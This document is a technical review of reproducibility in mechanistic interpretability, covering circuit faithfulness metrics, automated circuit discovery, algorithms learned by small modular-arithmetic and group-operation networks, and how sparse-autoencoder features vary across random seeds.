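Researchers who ablate everything outside a circuit have to decide what exactly to remove and what to put in its place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then varied the choices for the indirect-object circuit:

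- **Heads or connections.** Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections but ablated whole heads. Ablating connections instead raised the score substantially.
- **Replacement values.** Values from a single other prompt gave lower scores than averages over many prompts.
- **Token positions.** The published circuit specifies the positions at which each head matters. Ignoring them, and so keeping a head either everywhere or nowhere, lowered the score.

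Depending on the combination, the score could exceed 100% or fall below zero. A score below zero would mean that the circuit made "John" the more likely output. The test that best matches the published claim ablates connections at specific positions, and its median score was well above 100%.

The score also depended on whether researchers averaged over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own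 logit difference was close to zero.

Two teams can report very different faithfulness scores for the same circuit even if the circuit is real and neither team made a mistake, because different ablations test different claims. Setting activations to zero removes everything they carry, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with their average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only which name it should be. A circuit that passes the second test explains the choice between "Mary" and "John", but not why the model outputs a name at all.

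A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning that their designers had built the algorithm directly into the network's weights. The other four came from trained networks. Three of the tests were strict:

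- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a randomly added one.

Both synthetic circuits passed all three tests, but the indirect-object circuit failed them all. It outperformed the full model on only 24% of prompts, and Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its connections with little effect. A circuit for induction in a small two-layer network passed the independence and minimality tests. It is unclear whether a circuit that completes Python documentation is minimal, because the main results list it as minimal but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections were significant.

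A looser test compared each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is not an arbitrary set of connections.

The circuit's failure on the equivalence test is also less serious than it sounds. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the published circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts. The test compares the margins by which the circuit and the model favor a name, and the circuit's margin is smaller.

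### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. It replaces the value on each connection with one from a corrupted prompt and drops the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. It recovered most of the connections in circuits that people had found by hand.

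This is evidence that the earlier circuits were not just the product of one team's judgement, but it is not fully independent, because ACDC uses the same kind of intervention as the manual searches. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny synthetic network that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in every prompt. Zeroing that connection breaks the network, but replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing. ACDC had seemed to miss part of the circuit because the reference circuit was based on zeroing, while ACDC used replacement. When Miller and colleagues corrected the reference, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

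Testing connections one at a time is slow. An exact calculation takes two runs of the model per connection and prompt, which for GPT-2 small and 100 prompts comes to about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of patching a connection *e* from the slope of the output score:

*S*(*e*) ≈ (*M*ₑ(*x*′) − *M*ₑ(*x*)) · ∂*Y*/∂*M*ₑ

The first factor is the change in the connection's value between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the second is the slope, meaning how steeply the output score changes with a small change in that value. A single calculation gives the slopes for all connections. The estimate is poor when the output does not change linearly with the connection's value, so EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

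Researchers commonly use faithfulness to choose among the circuits that such methods return. Geng and colleagues tested this practice by taking pairs of equal-sized circuits and checking whether the more faithful one also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated methods, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, the more faithful circuit agreed less often in 13% to 24% of pairs. When they restored some of the full model's original signals in 100 selected cases, the faithfulness ranking reversed in 96, which suggests that the ablation caused much of the problem. However, their test of agreement also involves an ablation, so both measures are imperfect.

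### How much the circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues examined how much the scores and circuits change when the network stays the same. The tasks were indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and "Greater-Than", in which a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should be completed with a number above 73. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters.

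They started with the score of a single connection, which is the effect of patching it. If the score has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* across prompts, its coefficient of variation is

CV = *σ* / |*μ*|

For exact scores in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half its mean (a CV of about 0.5). EAP's estimates varied more, often with a CV above 1. Much of the noise in EAP's estimates therefore comes from the approximation, but a substantial part comes from variation in the effects themselves.

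A variable score can still have a reliable average. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, which is about 5% of the mean for a CV of 0.5 and 10% for a CV of 1. The method keeps only the top connections, so if many connections have similar averages near the cut-off, these small errors determine which of them end up in the circuit.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on their 100 resampled datasets and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. Drawing with replacement in this way is called bootstrap resampling. A sample as large as the original dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the others. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard indices were as follows:

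| | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over models and tasks | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

These figures can make the overlap between the circuits in GPT-2 small look smaller than it was. The indirect-object circuits had about 20 connections each, so an index of 0.67 means that two circuits typically shared about 16 connections, and 0.88 means about 19. Even so, 0.67 is below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest.

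One case inflates the averages. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the overlap was 1.00, but the circuit was a single connection. Without that case, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

The low Llama figures are hard to interpret because the circuits explain the behaviour poorly. Under bootstrap resampling, the indirect-object circuits in those models disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts. Their instability is therefore little evidence about whether the model has a stable mechanism.

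It is also odd that bootstrap samples gave so much less overlap than new datasets, since a bootstrap imitates drawing a new dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues take the gap to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But the circuits also differed in quality. Those for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model 66% of the time with bootstrap samples and 15% of the time with new datasets. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the datasets probably differed in some other way, such as their size.

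The analyst's settings could matter even more than the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the analysis on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven, which they call the median circuit. For Greater-Than, one version of EAP-IG returned 10 connections, three of which were among the median circuit's 28, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. For indirect objects, another version shared one connection with the median circuit, for an index of 0.071.

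These circuits barely overlap, but the ones for indirect objects also matched the model poorly. Their disagreement with the model stayed at 69% whether they had three connections or twelve, so they may have been too small to reproduce the behaviour at all.

For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, replacing the sum of the scores with their median, or patched values with averages, left the circuit's 20 connections unchanged. Switching from EAP-IG to plain EAP gave 12 connections and an overlap of 0.39. A version of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations instead of inputs gave five connections, only one of which was in the median circuit. Although some of these circuits overlapped little, they all disagreed with the full model on only 10% to 14% of prompts.

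### Comparing one circuit with another

The overlap also depends on which parts of two circuits a researcher compares and how. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary network with circuits from one trained with 75% of its weights forced to zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to what random selection would give, but the overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads was much higher.

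Much of that agreement arose because many heads had equal scores and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the overlap fell sharply.

For example, suppose four heads stand out in each network, with no overlap between the two sets, and all the other heads tie. If ties go to the lowest-numbered heads, the same six heads could fill the remaining places in both top-ten lists. The lists would then share 6 of 14 different heads, giving an index of 0.43, even though the networks have no important head in common. With more than a thousand heads, breaking ties at random would bring the index close to zero. Sheng and Fu compared two separately trained networks, not two analyses of GPT-2 small, but the same artefact can affect any comparison of top-ten lists.

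Overlap between two circuits is also a weak guide to whether one can perform the other's task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from variants of the same task, such as indirect-object sentences with three people instead of two, and ran each circuit on the other variant. In 86 of 136 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other's variant. The median Jaccard index was nearly the same for these pairs (0.55) as for pairs in which both circuits worked (0.54), though it was lower for pairs in which neither did (0.45).

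The best method of discovering circuits is equally uncertain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG and a newer method, relevance patching, to extract circuits for six tasks, including indirect objects, from five models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

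### Is there a stable core?

Méloux and colleagues raise a possible objection to their own results. Their index counts every connection equally, so if a few important connections always appear while many minor ones appear only sometimes, the index will make the circuit look less stable than it is.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the strongest support for this idea. The researchers ran ACDC on a task in which models of the Pythia family copy a sequence, and extracted a separate circuit for each of four bands of inputs, grouped by frequency. They kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the four circuits. In all the models with more than 70 million parameters, these connections recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. The shared connections also included the known copying mechanism. Even the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit were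 not specialised, since 81% to 97% of their benefit carried over to other bands.

The evidence for a core set of heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects is good. Nainani and colleagues found all 26 heads again on prompts where the published procedure should have failed, although they used the same discovery method as Wang and colleagues. The evidence for a core set of connections is mixed. Bootstrap circuits from one version of EAP-IG shared about four fifths of their connections, but circuits from different versions could share only one. Méloux and colleagues measured how often connections recurred, but not how well the recurring ones performed by themselves. The obvious next step would be to test that, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did for copying.

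Their results for Greater-Than suggest that its circuits share only a very small core. They varied several settings at once and obtained 330 circuits in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. Seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, according to the paper, although its list of frequencies shows only four. Mahale found that different circuits in GPT-2 small barely agreed in function, which is also evidence against assuming that differing circuits generally share a hidden core.

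A core can also be stable without being specific to the task. One of the four connections that recurred most often for Greater-Than runs from head 9 in layer 9 to the output, and that head is also one of the three name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Li and Subramani found the same pattern on a larger scale. When they described circuits as sets of attention heads and blocks of neurons, a median of 89% of a single prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG. Circuits described as sets of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but not consistent across prompts, with a median of 4% recurring.

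The shared parts were mostly blocks of neurons, which seem to matter for almost everything the models do. Wang and colleagues left those blocks out of their circuit, so their 26 heads may be more specific to indirect objects than the automatically discovered circuits. Li and Subramani did not study GPT-2 small, so their results do not establish whether this is true.

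## Small networks that learn modular addition and group operations

All the work on the indirect-object circuit concerns one set of weights, and nobody knows in advance what mechanism those weights should contain. Small networks trained on arithmetic avoid both limits, because a researcher can train a hundred of them from different seeds, run each on every possible input and compare the findings with known mathematics. Even so, two teams studying the same kind of network on the same task published conflicting explanations of how it worked.

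### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. They represented the numbers as arbitrary tokens, which didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs. It got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delay that researchers call grokking.

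From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. With a modulus of 12, each number *n* could sit at an angle of 30° × *n*, so that 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

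cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer by cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *C* is the candidate's angle. The right answer, 2, is at 60° and scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

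This example uses a frequency of 1, so the numbers go round the circle once. At frequency *k* they go round *k* times. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency scores the right answer only slightly above some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores puts it well below the right answer. The main network used five frequencies.

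The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with this sum lowered the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that the remaining 5% is mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not.

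### What a new seed changes

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks with the same design and new seeds. All of them used the same algorithm, but at different frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No two networks share more than one frequency, so the Jaccard index never exceeds 0.14. There are three matches across the ten pairs of networks, about as many as the 2.8 expected on average from choosing at random among the 56 distinct frequencies. But in each of the four new networks, removing its listed frequencies made performance worse than guessing, and removing everything else improved performance.

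The mathematics explains why the frequencies vary. Multiplying every number by 2, modulo 113, keeps all the sums correct but turns each frequency into another one. Because the tokens are arbitrary labels and 113 is prime, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two claims about what networks have in common. Strong universality is the claim that all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, while weak universality is the claim that they follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The five networks are evidence for the weak claim and against the strong one. Whether either claim holds for language models is a separate question, since their tasks lack such neat symmetry.

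### The clock and the pizza

Even the algorithm a network learns can change with the network's design. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other had attention that did not depend on the input. Both added correctly and placed the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

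The standard network used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It multiplies values from one input by values from the other, which attention makes possible. The fixed-attention network instead averaged the two points. With a modulus of 12, the midpoint between the points for 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and the midpoint between those for 2 and 0 lies in the direction of 30°. Both pairs add up to 2, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. This procedure replaces multiplication with absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

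The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The two formulas for the score of candidate *c* show the difference, with *w* as the angle between consecutive numbers:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

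The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several frequencies, each with its own circle, helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

Two measurements confirmed the difference. The first compared how the output score responds to small changes in each input. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so the responses should match. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.99 in the fixed-attention network but 0.33 in the standard one. The second measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. This dependence was strong only in the fixed-attention network, as the pizza formula predicts.

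A researcher who tested only the clock formula on the fixed-attention network might well have accepted it. It explained about 75% of the variance in the network's scores for each of the three main circles, which is within the 60–80% that Barez and colleagues consider typical for circuits. But the clock formula was wrong, and the pizza formula explained 99%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually between fixed and normal. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks near the boundary may combine both algorithms. Many others used neither in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met the strict criterion for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Nanda and colleagues had reported broadly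 consistent results for networks of different depths, so the two papers give different impressions of how common the circular solution is. The strict criterion and the different training settings may explain part of this difference.

### Two explanations for shuffling cards

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as turning a clock hand or shuffling cards. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing two shuffles in a row has the same result as some single shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks with one layer of neurons to output that single shuffle when given the two.

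Their explanation relies on representations, which assign a matrix to every action so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two actions. For shuffles, the simplest choice is a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. The sum of its diagonal, called the trace, counts the cards that stay in place. To check whether *c* is the combination of *a* and *b*, one can do both shuffles and then undo *c*. If *c* is right, all five cards are back in place and the trace is 5. If *c* is wrong, at least two cards are out of place and the trace is at most 3.

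According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them and uses the trace to score every candidate *c*. These matrices cannot be split into independent parts. The two most common kinds are the "standard" representation, with 4 × 4 matrices, and the "sign", a single number that indicates whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the procedure reduces to the Fourier algorithm.

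The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In the main network, the traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The researchers could recover the product matrices from the activations almost perfectly. Removing the standard representation's product raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Across 50 networks with different seeds, the number and choice of representations varied. The researchers also trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and concluded that all of these networks used the algorithm.

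Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that, for almost every neuron, the shuffles fall into a few classes, and the neuron receives nearly the same input value for every shuffle in a class. One class might contain all shuffles that move the first card to position 2. These classes are called cosets of a subgroup, a smaller set of shuffles that is itself a group, such as those that leave the first card in place.

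For example, one neuron might test whether two shuffles together move a card from position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some intermediate position, and the second moves a card from some position to position 5. The card ends up in position 5 only if the two positions are the same. The neuron adds one value for each shuffle:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
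| First shuffle moves the card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second shuffle moves a card from here to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the positions match. If it is positive, the neuron becomes active, which rules out every answer that moves the card from position 1 to position 5. The neuron is inactive when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Testing all 25 combinations of starting and final position is enough to identify any shuffle.

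Stander and colleagues supported the coset explanation with interventions across 128 training runs. For example, reversing the sign of one shuffle's values reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both left it at 100%, as the explanation predicts.

### How the third paper settled it

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 more networks on shuffles of five cards (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). In every network, the neurons' input values came from the entries of a representation's matrices and were constant on cosets. The two observations were therefore compatible, but neither explained how the neurons worked together.

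The missing structure is easiest to picture with four cards, whose 24 shuffles correspond to the 24 ways of rotating or reflecting a regular tetrahedron onto itself, with one card per corner. A neuron's value for a shuffle is the position of one corner after the move, measured along a fixed line. The matrices determine where the corner goes, as Chughtai and colleagues' explanation requires. All shuffles that send the corner to the same place give the same value, which produces the cosets. For five cards, the corresponding figure has five corners in four dimensions.

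In a complete circuit of this kind, there is at least one neuron for every ordered pair of corners *b* and *b*′, and all of them use the same line *a*. Together they give a candidate answer *z* the score

−Σ max(0, *a* · (*b* − *b*′)) × (*b* · *ρ*(*u*)*b*′)

where the sum covers all pairs. Here *u* is the shuffle that remains after undoing both inputs from *z*, and *ρ*(*u*) is its matrix. If *z* is right, *u* moves nothing. The last factor is then large only when *b* and *b*′ are the same corner, and for those pairs the first factor is zero. If *z* is wrong, *u* moves some corners onto others, and the sum can then subtract large terms. The right answer therefore gets the highest score.

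This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest figure for the standard representation has five corners and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten corners and needs 100. Across all the representations, the number of corners predicts how often networks learn each one, but matrix size does not. This is good evidence for Wu and colleagues' explanation, because they had not designed it to fit those 50 networks.

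They also tested the explanations by turning each one into a mathematical proof about a network's accuracy. The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin in step 2 exceeds the limit in step 3. The real network must answer these correctly.

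A false explanation cannot inflate the result, because step 3 measures the distance to the real network. Running all 14,400 inputs would also establish the accuracy, but using a good explanation should take less computation. For the corner explanation, one run of the idealised network is enough for step 2, because the score depends only on *u*.

Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the corner proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that fitted the explanation on inspection and almost 0% for the other 45, which brought the average for all 100 down to 50.4%. In those 45 that did not fit, some pairs of corners were missing or the neurons did not share a single line. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network, and the representation explanation, which leaves the multiplication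 step unspecified, did not yield a useful guarantee either.

A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions about everything that explanation left open. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Their own explanation also did not fit 48% of the networks trained on shuffles of four cards, or 78% of those trained on the even shuffles of five cards.

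### Evidence that repeats but does not discriminate

Rerunning the code, retraining the networks or rebuilding the experiment would not have exposed the gaps in either of the first two explanations, because all 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks have the properties that the earlier teams reported. Those teams mistakenly inferred from a real property of the neurons that they understood the network's algorithm.

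Wu and colleagues showed this most directly by repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so the coset explanation cannot apply. The interventions nevertheless had much the same effects on accuracy:

| Intervention | Shuffles of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
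| Exchange the two inputs' values | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the neurons' cut-off at zero with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but a network passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks that used a different algorithm also passed. Testing more seeds would have made this result more precise without resolving the ambiguity.

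Chughtai and colleagues' ablations had a similar limitation. In the neurons for the standard representation, the product matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in activity, while the two inputs' own matrices accounted for 76.7% and 12.1% remained unexplained. Removing everything except the product did no harm, so the researchers were right that only the product affected the output. But the ablations could not show how the neurons had computed the product, a question the researchers had left open. Lan and colleagues use the dispute as their main example in arguing that interpretability research needs a system for auditing claims.

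### Broader accounts and what they leave out

Later research has found parts of the original account in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. This network also encoded the inputs as periodic features and combined them in line with the trigonometric identities. The study extends Nanda and colleagues' finding to a new kind of model, but it followed their method of reading out the result, so it shares any weakness in that method.

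*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a description that covers both the clock and the pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders together can identify a number. For example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5 must be 11. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a frequency can still group numbers approximately by remainder. At frequency 14 with a modulus of 113, the numbers 0, 8 and 16 land on almost the same spot, so this frequency roughly sorts numbers by their remainder when divided by 8. The paper calls such groupings approximate cosets, and the network finds the answer where several of them overlap.

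The paper reports that this description fits every architecture tested. It also complicates Wu and colleagues' comparison, because a looser version of the coset explanation could apply to addition modulo 53.

Such a broad description is more likely to fit another network than a description of the clock or pizza algorithm alone, but it omits the difference between the two algorithms. That difference determines which sums a network is most likely to get wrong.

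## Sparse-autoencoder features when the dictionary is retrained

Researchers studying modular addition could check a network's circles and frequencies against known mathematics. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model should contain, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates. Each SAE starts from its own random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features.

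### Why training can end in different places

An SAE's encoder calculates the sparse list *z* from the activations *h*, and its decoder calculates the approximation *ĥ*:

*z* = *σ*(*Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *W* holds the encoder's weights, *D* is the dictionary, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. The function *σ* sets most entries in *z* to zero.

SAEs commonly keep *z* sparse in one of two ways. An L1 SAE, the standard form described earlier, replaces negative entries with zero and relies on the penalty *λ*‖*z*‖₁, which pushes every entry towards zero, including the useful ones. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty added to the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². If the encoder returns 5, 3, 2 and 0.5 and *k* is 2, the TopK SAE keeps the 5 and the 3 and sets the other two to zero.

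Many different dictionaries can have almost the same error. Some differ only in the order of their features, which is harmless, but others contain different features. Suppose ten rare concepts are equally frequent and equally strong, and the dictionary has room for three of them. There are 120 ways to choose three, all with the same error, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. The problem is non-convex, meaning that the error has many separate low points.

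### Matching two dictionaries

Feature 12 in one dictionary has no special relation to feature 12 in another, so researchers first have to pair the features up by cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one-to-one pairing. For example, two dictionaries of three features each might have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
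| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Pairing A1 with B1, its nearest neighbour, leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total cosine of 1.51. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 2.10, the highest possible total. Two of the three pairs in this best matching exceed the usual cut-off of 0.7, so the dictionaries share 67% of their features. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the cosines of the matched pairs, ignoring minus signs, which gives 0.70. An older measure averages the cosine of each A feature with its nearest neighbour, even if two features share a neighbour, and gives 0.75. Because these measures give different numbers for the same pair of dictionaries, results from different measures are not directly comparable.

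A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees, is hard to reach by chance in a space of several hundred dimensions, because two random directions there are almost always close to perpendicular. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no pair reached 0.7. Genuine matches were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

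### Same model, same data, new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one block of neurons in Pythia 160M. The SAEs each had 32,768 features, used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and its decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

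The Llama dictionaries were four times as large, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of dictionary size. Within Pythia, overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features per token, and it increased with longer training. Overlap was similar across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. Paulo and Belrose found that features depended on the seed in several models and on two datasets.

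They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell increasingly slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that each new SAE would learn some features that no earlier one had learned.

Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use the explanation to guess which passages would activate the feature. One explanation, about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1. That feature's best available match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have had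 no reason to think the model distinguishes such citations.

Earlier studies compared the features themselves, not just the training error, and reported that more than 90% were shared between seeds in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used an L1 penalty. Size cannot fully explain the disagreement, because one of those studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), started with dictionaries of 46,080 features, more than Paulo and Belrose used for Pythia. The penalty is a likelier cause, because Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between L1 SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

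Similar error is poor evidence that two SAEs have similar features. Braun and colleagues trained one SAE to reproduce GPT-2's activations and another to preserve its output. Inserting them into the model raised its prediction error by almost the same amount, 0.145 and 0.144, but the first used 69 active features per token and the second used 28. The features of SAEs trained to preserve the output were also not robust to a change of random seed.

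A fixed seed can also make features look more universal than they are. One team matched features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good matches depended on this.

### Which features come back

With two SAEs, each feature either has a match or does not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, wanted a probability for each feature, so they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated a feature's chance of reappearing as

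*p̂* = (other SAEs with a match) / 95

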